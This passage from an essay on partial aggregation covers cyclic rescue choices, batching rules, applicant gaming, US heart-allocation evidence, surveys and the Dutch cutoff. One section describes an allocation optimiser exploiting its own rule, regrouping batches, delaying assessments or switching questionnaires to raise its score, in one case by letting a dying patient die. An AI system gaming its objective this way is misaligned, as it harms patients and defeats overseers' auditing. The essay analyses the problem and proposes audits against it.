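| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | 1 life |

Each choice is correct by the rule. Together they save one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Choosing the rejected islands would have saved two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as many of each. This is the same cycle as in the three-group case, spread over three days.

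The loss can be much larger. If a system saves 200 arms rather than 10 lives, 40,000 fingers rather than 2,000 arms, and one life rather than 400,000 fingers, each choice is again correct at Wu's exchange rates, but the rejected options would have saved ten times as many lives, arms and fingers. Larger populations allow larger multiples. Ex ante relevance doesn't prevent this loss, because nothing here is uncertain.

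Wu replies that the principles linking single choices to sequences are false for reasons unrelated to aggregation. Suppose someone has no preference between coffee and tea, and adding a dollar to either wouldn't make them prefer it. On Monday they are permitted to choose tea when the alternative is coffee and a dollar, and on Tuesday to choose coffee when the alternative is tea and a dollar. They would then end up with one coffee and one tea, which they are not permitted to choose over the same drinks and two dollars.

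In that example the person can take the money, but the islands rule requires the worse result. A closer parallel is Wu's version of Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who receives $10,000 for each barely noticeable increase in an electric shock. Accepting each increase seems right, but a thousand of them lead to pain that the total payment can't justify. Wu concedes that cyclical preferences like these are far more controversial than partial aggregation.

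Wu thinks the linking principles combine two ways of choosing that a theory should keep apart. On the Immediate Perspective, only the effects of the present choice matter, including its effects on later options. Monday's choice doesn't affect Wednesday's islanders, so they give the rescuer no reason to choose either way on Monday. On the Planning Perspective, the rescuer compares the outcomes of whole sequences of choices and carries out one of the best sequences.

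Horton objects to both perspectives. If the rescuer could also save either set of three islands at once on Monday, the Immediate Perspective would favor the set that gives two lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, although it requires the other set when the choices come one by one. The Planning Perspective would require a rescuer with a weak heart to choose differently on Monday depending on whether they would live until Wednesday. Wu replies that the objection to each perspective relies on the other, so a defender of partial aggregation can answer by choosing one perspective.

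This defends the view against the charge of contradiction, but planning is harder than Wu suggests. Wu says that the Planning Perspective requires the rescuer to save all three rejected islands. However, the rule ranks four of the eight possible sequences in a cycle. Starting from the rejected islands, it favors saving one life instead of 3,200 fingers on Wednesday, then 40 arms instead of two lives on Monday, then 1,600 fingers instead of 80 arms on Tuesday. These changes produce the day-by-day result, which the rule ranks below the starting point. A planner therefore needs a further rule for cycles, such as Mann's.

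### When two choices are one decision

Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, presents a related dilemma about combining groups, which Hart illustrates with hospital wards. In one ward, five lost limbs outweigh one death. In another, 1,000 lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. If the hospital merges the wards, it must choose between preventing one death and 100 cases of paraplegia, or preventing five lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers. Hart thinks it should then help the first group, because one death outweighs 1,000 lost fingers, and it would be absurd if this changed when 100 cases of paraplegia were added to the dying person's side and only five lost limbs to the other.

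So the two losing groups win when combined. Hart agrees with Steuwer that no partially aggregative view can avoid such reversals, and accepts this one because merging the wards changes which claims compete. The lost limbs can now offset the paraplegias, which are closer to them in strength. Nothing then offsets the death, and the lost fingers don't count against it.

Horton objects that this makes trivial facts decisive. Suppose an agent can press one button in each of two pairs. Whether they make one decision or two might depend on whether their arms are long enough to reach both pairs at once. Hart answers that the number of decisions depends on whether choosing from one pair restricts the agent's options in the other, not on timing or reach. If one choice restricts the other, the agent makes one decision, and otherwise they make two.

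An allocator can apply this test to patients who share a budget. Treating one leaves less for the rest, so everything the budget pays for seems to belong to one decision. But the test doesn't help with Wu's islands. The rescuer's choice on one day doesn't limit the choices on the other days, so they count as three decisions, and the rescuer still ends up with half of what the rejected islands offered.

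### Right in every state, worse for everyone

A system's choice can also depend on when it learns the facts. In Kowalczyk's puzzle, one person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. A ship with medicine can reach only two of the islands, but fog hides which two. The ship is equally likely to be near A with B in reach, near B with C in reach, or near C with A in reach. Going to the farther island means a stressful delay for the people there.

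The farther island is the right choice in all three states, because saving arms outweighs preventing the death, saving fingers outweighs saving arms, and preventing the death outweighs saving fingers. This supports going there without waiting for the fog to lift. But each islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whether the captain always goes to the nearer island or always goes to the farther one, and going to the farther one adds stress, so going to the nearer island gives everyone better prospects.

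An ex post system would head for the farther island. An ex ante system would head for the nearer one in the fog, then turn around once it learned its position, whatever that position was. Kowalczyk concludes that supporters of partial aggregation have to give up either the principle that a choice that is right in every state is right overall, or the principle that one shouldn't choose what is worse for everyone's prospects. An ex ante system would need a rule about whether to act on its plan or wait for better information.

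### Single decisions, whole policies and fixed periods

A system that decides case by case applies the Immediate Perspective, whether or not its designer intended this. It could instead score a whole policy at once, or score together all the claims that arrive in a fixed period.

A system that scores each decision separately needs no forecast and can explain each result by pointing to the people who were competing at the time. The drawback is a record like the one on Wu's islands. An auditor who checked every decision would find no mistake, even if the opposite decisions would have saved twice as many people from every kind of harm. Lazar suggests that a defender of an ex post rule might say it is permissible to start a series of risks if each act in it is permissible, but considers this a stretch.

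Scoring a whole policy avoids choosing a set of results that is worse in every respect than another available set, if the system has a rule for cycles. Across a population, though, the two ways of measuring risk lead towards opposite extremes. Suppose a policy would prevent 100 deaths among ten million people, and nobody knows who the victims would be. Under the ex ante rule, each person has a claim of 0.001, which is too weak to exclude headaches, so the policy is weighed against headaches as it would be in a plain sum. Under the ex post rule, somebody would die in nearly every state, so the relative cutoff works like a fixed one at a strength of 10, and competing claims below that count for almost nothing.

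A fixed period, such as a week, is a compromise, but its length affects which claims count. Suppose life-threatening cases arrive at random, on average once every ten days, and the system measures every claim against the strongest in the period. Mild impairments then count on about 90 percent of days, in about 50 percent of weeks and in only 5 percent of 30-day months. Switching from weekly to monthly processing, perhaps to reduce administrative work, would exclude most of the mild impairments that previously counted.

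The designer can also fix the anchor in advance for the whole period and let the system decide each case as it arrives. The weights then stay the same every day, so separate decisions add up consistently as long as they don't share a budget. The table applies this to Wu's islands, with death as the anchor, so that arms count and fingers don't.

| Method | Lives saved | Arms saved | Fingers saved |
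|---|---|---|---|
| Each day on its own | 1 | 40 | 1,600 |
| The three rejected islands | 2 | 80 | 3,200 |
| Death as the anchor on all three days | 1 | 120 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 0 | 40 | 4,800 |

With a fixed anchor, no other sequence of choices saves more lives or more arms without saving fewer of the other. But on Tuesday the system saves 80 arms instead of 1,600 fingers, even though no life is at stake that day. The rule therefore works as a fixed threshold for the whole period, with the same neglect of weaker claims.

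Whichever unit the designer chooses, the system should fix that unit's boundaries before applications arrive, because anyone who can move a case between batches can change who gets treated.

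## How applicants and optimisers can exploit the rules

Moving a case between batches is one of several ways to exploit these rules. Applicants, or doctors and charities acting for them, can change the information that the system receives. Checking applicants' honesty does not stop an optimiser from raising its own score if it controls how claims are grouped, timed or measured, because it can do so with accurate information.

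### Overstating a claim

Suppose an applicant with a claim of strength 9.5 competes with a dying person, and the relevance cutoff is 0.1. If the applicant reports a strength of 10.5, a plain sum rises by 1, but a sum with a hard cutoff rises by 10.5 because the claim was previously excluded. The table shows how much several exaggerations add to an option's total. The sigmoid is the smooth gate described earlier, with a width of 0.02.

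| True and reported strength | Plain sum | Hard cutoff | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 reported as 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 7 reported as 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 9.5 reported as 10.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 reported as 13 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 5 reported as 15 | 10 | 15 | 13.5 |

With a hard cutoff at 10, someone at 7 gains nothing by exaggerating unless they can claim to be at 10. The sigmoid removes the large reward for crossing that line but spreads most of it over the surrounding range, so every small exaggeration helps a little, and small exaggerations are the hardest to detect.

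A fixed lexical threshold creates a larger reward for overstating a claim. If a doctor records a mild impairment as severe, the claim moves to the upper tier, where it outranks all the lower-tier claims in the country combined.

The Hooker-Williams function rewards people for appearing to be the worst off. Suppose a thousand people are all within Δ of the lowest level, which is 20. Raising someone from 25 to 26 adds nothing to the score. If that person claims to be at 19, raising them to 20 appears to add 1,000.

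### Bundling small claims

Applicants can bring back full aggregation by bundling their claims, because the relevance cutoff applies to each recorded claim separately. A thousand separate headaches have no weight against a death. But if a charity applies for all thousand people and the system records a single claim, its strength is 10, which is just enough to be relevant. A single claim for 10,001 such people would outweigh the death.

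The sigmoid doesn't prevent gains from bundling small claims into one large claim. A thousand headaches total about 0.07 against a death when counted separately, but 5 when bundled. Bundling makes no difference in a plain sum. It also doesn't work under Liao and Lim's threshold if the tiers depend on what a condition does to each person, because a thousand headaches don't stop anyone from walking or thinking.

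Allowing one claim per person solves most of the problem, but a person can still bundle complaints over time. Someone who expects a headache every day for 30 years could combine nearly 11,000 headaches into one claim with a total strength of 110. That may be reasonable if the treatment is a permanent cure, which would be a large benefit, but not if it is a single pill. The system should therefore measure the benefit of the treatment on offer rather than the total strength of the patient's complaints.

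### Silencing rival claims

An applicant can also gain by overstating their own claim so that other people's claims become irrelevant. For example, ten people with severe impairments might have claims of strength 11 each (110 in total), while 100 people with mild impairments have claims of 1.2 each (120 in total). The mild claims count because 1.2 is just over the cutoff of a tenth of 11, so the mild group wins on total strength. If one person in the severe group reports a strength of 12.1, the cutoff rises to 1.21 and none of the mild claims count. The severe group then wins by 111.1 to 0, and would win even against a million mild impairments. Both anchoring rules allow this.

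Under Anchor by Strength, a supporter of the severe group can exploit the rule without lying. They only have to refer a dying patient whom the system would treat under either plan, because that patient's claim still stops the mild claims from counting, as in the earlier hospital budget. Under Anchor by Competition, the referral changes nothing.

A smooth gate only weakens the effect. With a width of 0.0037, the overstated claim still cuts the mild group's total from about 110.5 to 53, enough to reverse the choice.

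Henning's voting rule has the opposite weakness, because adding a claim can make previously irrelevant claims count. Eighty-four people with mild impairments normally get no vote against a dying person. If they recruit one person with a severe impairment, that person's claim links theirs to the dying person's, and the group wins by 111.8 to 100.

### Losing options and money pumps

In the earlier three-group case, removing an option the system wouldn't choose could change the result, which gives people a reason to add or withdraw options strategically. Under Voorhoeve's global relevance and Mann's rule, supporters of *S* (ten severe impairments) can defeat *M* (a hundred mild ones) by proposing *D*, which saves one dying person, even though nobody will carry out *D*. Supporters of *M* would want *D* withdrawn. Under Henning's rule, supporters of *M* can defeat *D* by adding *S*.

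A money pump exploits the cycle. Suppose an allocator has reserved its funds for *D*, and a contractor offers to redirect them to *S* for a fee of $1,000. The allocator accepts because *S* beats *D*. The contractor then offers to switch the funds to *M* for another $1,000, and back to *D* for another $1,000. After three changes, the allocator has its original plan and $3,000 less. It accepts every offer as long as it values each fee at less than 10, the narrowest of the three margins.

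The pump works only if the system compares options two at a time and can reverse its plans. Nobody can reverse a treatment that a patient has already had, so the danger is greatest while funds and hospital beds are reserved but not yet used. A system could compare all three options at once, select *S* by Mann's rule, and refuse later offers. It would then keep *S* even though a direct comparison favours *M*.

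The table shows which rules are open to each method.

| Rule | Overstating | Bundling | Silencing | Adding a losing option | Money pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | In proportion | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed lexical threshold | Large gain at the line | Only if strength sets the tier | No | No | No |
| Hooker-Williams | Large gain at the bottom | Yes | Yes, by adding someone very badly off | No | No |
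| Anchor by Strength | Large gain at the cutoff | Yes | Yes, by any strong claim in the batch | Yes | In pairwise choices |
| Anchor by Competition | Large gain at the cutoff | Yes | Yes, by a rival's claim | Yes, in larger menus | In pairwise choices |
| Mann's rule | Large gain at the cutoff | Yes | Yes, by a rival's claim | Yes | In pairwise choices |
| Smooth gate | Gain spread out | Yes | Yes, but weaker near the cutoff | If the menu sets the anchor | If each pair sets the anchor |

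### Heart transplants after 2018

The best-documented evidence comes from organ allocation in the United States. It is mainly about overstated claims, since each heart goes to one patient and there are no claims to add up. But the urgency tiers for hearts work much like a series of fixed thresholds, and doctors can move a patient across them by changing the treatment.

In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, replaced the three urgency tiers for adult heart transplant candidates with six. Patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a catheter device that helps the heart pump, could now qualify for status 2, the second most urgent. Patients stable on a durable implanted pump dropped to status 4. Commenters had warned in 2016 that this would encourage doctors to use balloon pumps, which are relatively easy to insert. *Amend Adult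 Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023) reports that the share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13 percent before the change to nearly 40 percent after it.

Early data showed a shift in practice. Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, compared about 1,600 patients listed between December 2018 and April 2019 with a similar number from the same months a year earlier. They worked out which status each earlier patient would have had under the new rules. Listings with balloon pumps rose by 4 percentage points, while listings with low-dose inotropes, drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, fell by 18 points. The share of patients in status 2 was 14 points higher than expected.

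*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) gives stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because it has a comparison group, which a general change in heart medicine should also have affected. It covers 384 admissions to 14 intensive care units for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. The share of patients who received a temporary device rose from 25.4 to 42.6 percent at seven US transplant centres, but stayed at about 24 percent at seven units in Canada or at US hospitals without transplant programmes. The sample is small, though, and after adjustment for differences between patients, the increase in the odds of receiving a device at transplant centres could be anywhere from 13 percent to more than fourfold.

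Patients with restrictive, hypertrophic or congenital heart disease provide another clue, because these devices do not generally help them. Most joined the list in the fourth tier but were in the second when they received a transplant. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* attributes this to balloon pumps rather than to the exceptions created for these patients.

Doctors can also request an exception by arguing that a patient's need is as urgent as that of patients in a higher status. According to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, exceptions have risen to between 30 and 40 percent of listings, and reviewers approve more than 95 percent of requests. *Association of high-priority exceptions with waitlist mortality among heart transplant candidates* found that, among 12,458 candidates, the risk of dying on the waiting list was about half as high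 for those with exceptions as for others with the same status.

### Rival explanations

None of this proves that doctors gave patients treatment they didn't need. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* mentions that balloon pumps may have become more common because they are easy to use and some versions let patients walk while they wait. Shorter waits also make a temporary device more practical, and *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that the average wait for high-urgency patients fell from 71 to 19 days. These patients also had slightly more of some other illnesses after 2018, but the differences seem too small to explain a rise in balloon-pump use from 12 to 42 percent.

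Low death rates are hard to interpret too. Carmack reports that the death rate among waiting patients with balloon pumps came to resemble that of patients in status 3, which suggests that the pump patients were less urgent than others in status 2. But patients in status 2 often receive a heart within days, and the pump may have kept some of them alive. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* argues that patients with exceptions were given roughly the right status. Those in the top two statuses died less often than others there, but much more often than patients in the lower statuses.

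Doctors may also have been correcting a crude rule. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, think manipulation is widespread but acknowledge that an experienced doctor may see urgency that the official criteria miss. The comparison with other hospitals makes it likely that the new tiers changed treatment, but it can't show how much of the change was medically unjustified.

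The 2018 reform may still have helped patients overall. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* reports that deaths among the most urgent patients fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list.

In most of these cases nobody misreported anything, because the patient really did have the balloon pump. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* distinguishes such needless escalation from false reporting, such as a German scandal in which doctors exaggerated how ill their liver patients were. Organ donation then fell by 20 to 40 percent, so the manipulation reduced the supply for everyone. An allocator that checks only whether its records are true would detect the German doctors' false reports but not the unnecessary use of a balloon pump.

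### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this behaviour under the name strategic classification. An applicant can change the features that a classifier uses, but each change has a downside, such as the risk of bleeding from a balloon pump. The applicant makes the change if the expected benefit is greater than the downside.

Suppose an applicant gains 10 units from treatment and loses 4 for each point of exaggeration. Exaggerating by up to 2.5 points is then worthwhile, so people with true strengths as low as 7.5 will reach a cutoff of 10. A designer who knows these figures could raise the cutoff to 12.5, so that only people with true strengths of at least 10 would find it worthwhile to reach it. But people between 10 and 12.5 would then have to exaggerate to get treatment they already deserved. In the transplant system, this would mean putting devices into patients who had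 a strong enough claim without one.

Developers can also retrain a classifier on the data applicants produce in response to it, and repeat this until the results settle. Anagnostides and colleagues note that this process converges under certain assumptions. Even then, the final rule may be one that applicants routinely manipulate. Anagnostides and colleagues also recommend using causal inference to find features that actually affect medical urgency, so the model can rely less on features that doctors can easily change.

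Exaggerating is also easier for some applicants than for others. If everyone exaggerated by one point with equal effort, a plain ranking by strength would stay the same, although everyone would have spent that effort. In practice, a large hospital may find it easier to exaggerate than a small one does, so its patients would move ahead.

### Continuous scores for lungs and hearts

Replacing tiers with a continuous score is the real-world counterpart of the smooth gate. Lung patients have had a numerical urgency score since 2005, but the matching system also sorted them into classes. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes the case for a points system without hard boundaries between classes. OPTN introduced one in March 2023. Its Composite Allocation Score combines medical urgency, expected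 benefit after the transplant, how much harder a patient's biology makes it to find a match, and how efficiently the organ can be placed.

Early national studies suggest the score improved access for some previously disadvantaged patients, including people who need more than one organ, according to *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent*. These studies don't show whether doctors exaggerate less. Lung allocation would be a weak test of that anyway, because the old system already ranked urgency by a number.

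In May 2026, hearts were still allocated using six tiers, and a continuous score was in development. Anagnostides and colleagues expect such a score to remove the large gains from crossing a tier boundary, but they warn that doctors could still manipulate the features it uses. The sigmoid column in the first table also suggests this.

Interested parties can also exploit the way the weights are chosen. The score is a weighted sum, and OPTN set the weights for lungs partly by asking doctors, patients and others to compare the importance of different factors. Sharing organs over longer distances would benefit small rural centres and hurt urban ones, so both have an incentive to skew their answers.

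### When the allocator exploits its own rule

An optimiser that can choose the batches can exploit the rules without false or altered claims. In the earlier minibatch example, chance separated most of the 99 people with mild impairments from the one dying patient. An optimiser that chooses the batches can put the dying patient in a separate one. This raises the clinic's score to 118.8, against 100 for the operation, so the optimiser gets a higher score by letting the patient die.

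A system that controls timing could achieve the same effect by postponing the dying patient's assessment until after it had funded the clinic. A system that controls measurement could also exploit the rules. If a mild impairment scores 1.2 on one questionnaire and 1.3 on another, switching to the second raises the score by about 8 percent without helping anyone.

These cases show what a badly specified objective would reward. The transplant studies are about human organisations, so they aren't evidence that allocation software behaves this way. But some of these organisations control part of the process that regulators judge them on.

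Organ procurement organisations, which distribute organs from deceased donors, are allowed to bypass the queue when an organ would otherwise go to waste. In 2021 regulators began to monitor wasted organs more closely. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of kidneys placed out of sequence rose from 2 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2023. The number of discarded organs also rose, which casts doubt on whether the bypasses were necessary.

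They also looked for timing effects at transplant centres, whose reporting periods close in April and October. In data from 2010 to 2024, transplants and acceptance rates for donor hearts rose in May, as we would expect if centres had postponed risky operations until a new period began. The effect is small, and the pattern they highlight follows only the April deadline. They caution that the data don't establish a cause.

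Transplant centres also decide whom to remove from the waiting list. About 20 percent of heart candidates left the list for reasons other than a transplant or death. In more than a third of these cases the centre said the patient was too sick, and in nearly a third it gave the reason only as "Other". Removing a patient shortly before death can keep the death off the centre's record. An allocator that could drop hopeless cases from its own batch could similarly keep bad outcomes off its record.

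### Remedies and their costs

Random audits can discourage exaggeration even if they check few cases. Let *G* be the gain from an undetected exaggeration, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, and suppose that detected applicants also lose the gain. Applicants can expect to lose by exaggerating if *pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*. When *G* is 10 and *p* is 5 percent, the penalty must be above 190, nearly twice the strength of a death. No humane system could impose that on a patient, so the penalty would have to fall on the hospital, which makes many applications and can bear it over time.

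Audits also have to happen early enough to affect the allocation. Reviewers consider exception requests for hearts after the patient has received the higher status, and many patients have a transplant before the review. Reviewing requests in advance would avoid this, but could delay urgent treatment. Close supervision seems to change organisations' behaviour. The share of out-of-sequence placements fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 9 percent by early 2026, after federal scrutiny of them began in 2025.

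Another remedy is to judge need by independent measurements of illness instead of by the treatments patients receive. Donor livers once went first to patients in intensive care, and hospitals in areas with more competing transplant centres used intensive care more, although their patients weren't sicker. OPTN later removed intensive care from the criteria. However, measurements can miss something a doctor would notice.

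For hearts, OPTN considered moving patients with balloon pumps to status 3, but this would have disadvantaged those for whom the pump was the best treatment. Its board instead approved a stricter test in December 2023. Except in emergencies and some other cases, doctors must show that inotropes failed before they used the pump. Carmack reports that between 65 and 83 percent of earlier patients who qualified with a balloon pump would not have met the new test, because they had no record of inotrope treatment. Some may have had good medical reasons for going straight to the pump. The rule also covers similar devices, since doctors could otherwise have switched to those. It excludes devices that require major surgery, because the operation is a strong deterrent.

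Fixing batches in advance stops an optimiser from redrawing them, but applicants can still time their applications around a known deadline. Assigning cases to batches at random prevents both, although urgent cases would need a separate route. An auditor can also recalculate the system's score under many random groupings. If the system's own grouping scores much higher than the rest, the system may be exploiting the boundaries. This check requires more computation and access to every claim, including those the system postponed or dropped.

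Fixing the anchor for the whole reference population gives each claim the same weight whatever else is in the batch or on the menu. This prevents silencing, the use of losing options, and money pumps. Overstating and bundling claims are still possible, so the system needs audits and a rule of one claim per person. If the fixed anchor is death, mild impairments count for nothing even when nobody is dying.

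## Where the cutoff comes from and how well claims can be measured

A fixed anchor determines what the system measures claims against, but the cutoff still needs a value. The examples so far have used 0.1 because it fits Tomlin's relations, but that isn't evidence that 0.1 is the right value. Public opinion, moral theory and existing health policy offer some guidance but leave a wide range of values open. Measurement errors make the problem harder because they are most harmful near the cutoff.

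### What survey respondents accept

*How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023) reports an online survey of 446 UK adults. Respondents advised a health service director on whether to cure people with a fatal autoimmune disorder or people with a lesser condition, which was paraplegia in one question and a fungal toenail infection in the other. The analysis covers 389 respondents. Most of the others had not ranked the three conditions in the expected order of severity.

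Participants first chose between curing 100 people of a fatal disorder and curing 100 people of a lesser condition. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many cures of the lesser condition would be equally worth funding. They could give a number, say that some number would be enough but they didn't know which, or say that no number would be enough. When the lesser condition was toenail infections, 71 percent said no number would be enough, compared with 13 percent for paraplegia.

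In Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation*, the American participants advised a hospital manager who could afford one new operating room. Each quarter, the room could treat either ten patients with one condition or a larger number with a milder one. The conditions were acute appendicitis, a benign brain growth that causes constant headaches, knee damage and a small cyst on the hand. Participants compared all six pairs of conditions. After exclusions, 77 of the 127 people recruited remained, so the share of partial aggregators in the wider population could be about 11 percentage points higher or lower than in the sample.

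*Healthy Nails versus Long Lives* (Voorhoeve 2020) reviews four earlier surveys, including ones by Peter Ubel and colleagues (1996), Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2007) and Rueger (2015), whose online survey of philosophers and students was mentioned earlier. The table compares these three with the newer studies. Voorhoeve inferred the figures in the first two rows from published results.

| Survey | Sample | Partial aggregation | Full aggregation | Never aggregate |
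|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues | 42 US students | 36% | 60% | 5% |
| Damschroder and colleagues | 827 US adults | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| Rueger | 532, self-selected | 64% | 4% | 31% |
| Luptakova and Voorhoeve | 389 UK adults | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Kneer and Viehoff | 77 US adults | 58% | 3% | 39% |

The studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of this spread. Ubel and colleagues asked how many cures would produce the same benefit as saving ten lives. Someone can think that curing a million cysts would produce more benefit and still think it wrong to let ten people die in order to do it. Rueger asked what one should do, and found much more support for partial aggregation. Damschroder and colleagues compared quadriplegia with paraplegia and with paralysis of one foot, so their survey included no ailment minor enough that a partial aggregator would certainly exclude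 it.

The answer options may matter too. Kneer and Viehoff's participants had to enter a number or say that the manager should always treat the more serious condition. Those who thought some number would be enough but couldn't name one had no suitable answer. This may partly explain why 68 percent said that no number of brain growths could outweigh ten deaths, while so few people in the UK survey said the same about paraplegia.

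In the UK survey, 44 percent of respondents fit none of the three patterns. Most of them gave equal priority to 100 people with the fatal disorder and 100 with paraplegia, although they had rated the fatal disorder at least ten points worse on a 100-point scale. Luptakova and Voorhoeve chose the ten-point margin after the fact. Without it, the share of partial aggregators falls from 33 to 25 percent.

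These surveys can't locate a cutoff or show whether people use a fixed line or a relative one. The UK answers suggest only that many people would put it somewhere between a toenail infection and paraplegia. Someone with a fixed line just above the cyst would say "no number" whatever the cyst was compared with, while someone with a relative cutoff would say it less often as the more serious condition became milder. Neither pattern matches Kneer and Viehoff's data, in which 94 percent said "no number" when the more serious condition was appendicitis, 82 percent when it was the brain growth, and 86 percent when it was knee damage, the mildest of the three.

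### Ties and personal sacrifice

Kneer and Viehoff's other two experiments test more specific parts of the theory. One concerns Tadros's local relevance, under which a headache can break a tie between two deaths. The 109 participants read about Sally, who has one dose of antidote and can reach only one of two people dying of snake bites. If she goes to the second victim, she can also give an aspirin to that victim's husband, whose headache will otherwise last half an hour. About 55 percent said Sally should flip a coin.

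In another version, the husband has caught a disease that will give him a mild headache every week unless Sally treats it at once. Only 22 percent chose the coin in this version, and 67 percent said she should go right.

Kneer and Viehoff count the first result against purely local views. The two results together also fit Hart's proposal of a second, lower cutoff for ties. On that reading, a weekly headache is serious enough to break a tie between two lives, but a half-hour headache is not. The experiment can't confirm this, because Kneer and Viehoff didn't ask participants whether enough weekly headaches could outweigh a life.

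The third experiment tests whether people's views on relevance match their views on self-sacrifice, as Voorhoeve's rationale suggests they should. The 138 participants first decided whether a hospital near a sawmill should save many severed fingers or one life each quarter. About 66 percent said no number of fingers could outweigh the life. All participants then imagined rescuing a stranger from a burning building and marked the most serious injury they would be morally required to accept in the rescue.

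If people applied Voorhoeve's test, those who thought no number of lost fingers could outweigh a life would also think they must give up one of their own fingers to save a life. But 41 percent of them said they didn't have to. Kneer and Viehoff report no significant correlation between the two sets of answers, though one of their comparisons fits Voorhoeve's prediction. Among participants who thought enough fingers could outweigh a life, 60 percent said they could refuse to give up a finger, a statistically significant difference from the 41 percent in the other group. The connection therefore seems weak rather than absent.

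### From opinion to a number

Philosophers have two main reasons to care about such data. The first is that they use reflective equilibrium, revising principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. Defenders of partial aggregation rely heavily on judgments about cases, so their position would be weaker if only philosophers shared those judgments. The second reason, given by Luptakova and Voorhoeve, is legitimacy. A public body spends public money on the public's behalf, so it should use principles the public can regard as reasonable.

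Both reasons hold only if the answers express considered moral views. *Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements* (Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace 2019) reports that two-fifths of subjects used a shortcut instead. When two options differed noticeably in the number of people saved but the harms looked similar, these subjects saved the greater number. The shortcut led to choices that fit no standard theory of justice, and Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that judgments in such cases are untrustworthy.

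The shortcut could affect the evidence for partial aggregation. A respondent might let paraplegia outweigh death because the two look similar, but not let headaches outweigh death because they look too different. A survey would record this person as a partial aggregator without revealing why. In *Balancing small against large burdens*, Voorhoeve therefore considers one explanation that would discredit the public's judgments and another that would support them, and suggests that better surveys and moral argument could help decide between the two explanations.

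Even trustworthy judgments might not produce a usable number. In the burning-building question, answers clustered around having to accept no more than a bruised ankle and having to accept anything short of death. Under Voorhoeve's test, the first answer makes keeping a toe a relevant claim against a stranger's life, while the second makes every claim to avoid a nonfatal injury irrelevant. A designer who compromised by setting the cutoff at a finger would be choosing an answer that only 14 percent gave, even among those who thought fingers irrelevant to a life.

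Surveys can therefore help a designer decide whether to limit aggregation and avoid rules that most people would reject. They give much weaker grounds for choosing a cutoff of 0.1 rather than 0.05.

### Oregon's ranking

Oregon's 1990 cost-effectiveness ranking put tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis. After a public outcry, the state withdrew the plan.

Such a ranking is easy to produce. Suppose, for illustration, that capping a tooth has a strength of 1.2 and costs $50, while an appendix operation has a strength of 100 and costs $5,000. Capping ranks first because it yields 0.024 units of strength per dollar, compared with 0.020 for the operation. If the money runs out between the two, the operation goes unfunded.

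The outcry is evidence against that ranking, but it doesn't specifically support a cutoff. Doubling the strength assigned to preventing a death would also have put the operation first, and enough capped teeth could still have outweighed a life. To tell a cutoff from a steep trade-off, Oregon would have had to ask whether people thought the number of capped teeth that outweighed a life was too low, or thought that no number should outweigh one.

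### The Dutch cutoff

In 2006 the Dutch Council for Public Health and Health Care proposed a numerical cutoff for publicly funded treatment. Its report used quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), but Voorhoeve restates the criteria in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is the loss of a year in full health. Under the Council's first principle, public money would not be used to treat conditions that impose a burden of less than 0.1 DALY a year on an otherwise healthy person, such as fungal toenail infections. Because a national budget nearly always has to cover some life-saving treatment, a cutoff set relative to death works much like a fixed cutoff here.

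The second principle covered everything else. The state would pay up to €80,000 times the annual burden for each DALY that a treatment averted. If a condition has an annual burden *b* and lasts *T* years, the most that the state would pay to cure one person is therefore

€80,000 · *b*² · *T*.

For a 20-year-old who would otherwise die and lose 60 healthy years, this is €4.8 million. For 60 years of paraplegia, with a burden of 0.3, it is €432,000, so 12 such cases outweigh the death. For 60 years with a burden of 0.1, it is €48,000, so 101 cases outweigh the death. A burden of 0.099 is below the cutoff, so no number of cases outweighs the death, although 103 would without the cutoff.

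At least one real condition, erectile dysfunction, was at the cutoff. The Council's estimate for it was 0.1, so a slight downward revision would have ended its public funding.

The government at first rejected the plan, but a later coalition endorsed its outline in 2012. Luptakova and Voorhoeve, who express the burdens in QALYs, describe a 2018 version with three bands. It allowed €20,000 per DALY for annual burdens from 0.1 to 0.4, €50,000 for those up to 0.7, and €80,000 above that. The bands add two more jumps in the maximum payment. For example, raising a burden from 0.39 to 0.41 increases the maximum for a year of relief from €7,800 to €20,500.

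Voorhoeve supports the general approach but rejects the annual cutoff. Suppose a 20-year-old has a condition with a burden of 0.09 that will last for 60 years. The Council's rule excludes this condition, even though the total loss is 5.4 DALYs. Nobody has to give up five years of life to save a stranger, so the claim is relevant by Voorhoeve's test. Voorhoeve would instead measure the loss over a lifetime, and tentatively puts the cutoff at or below 0.33 DALY, about four months of healthy life.

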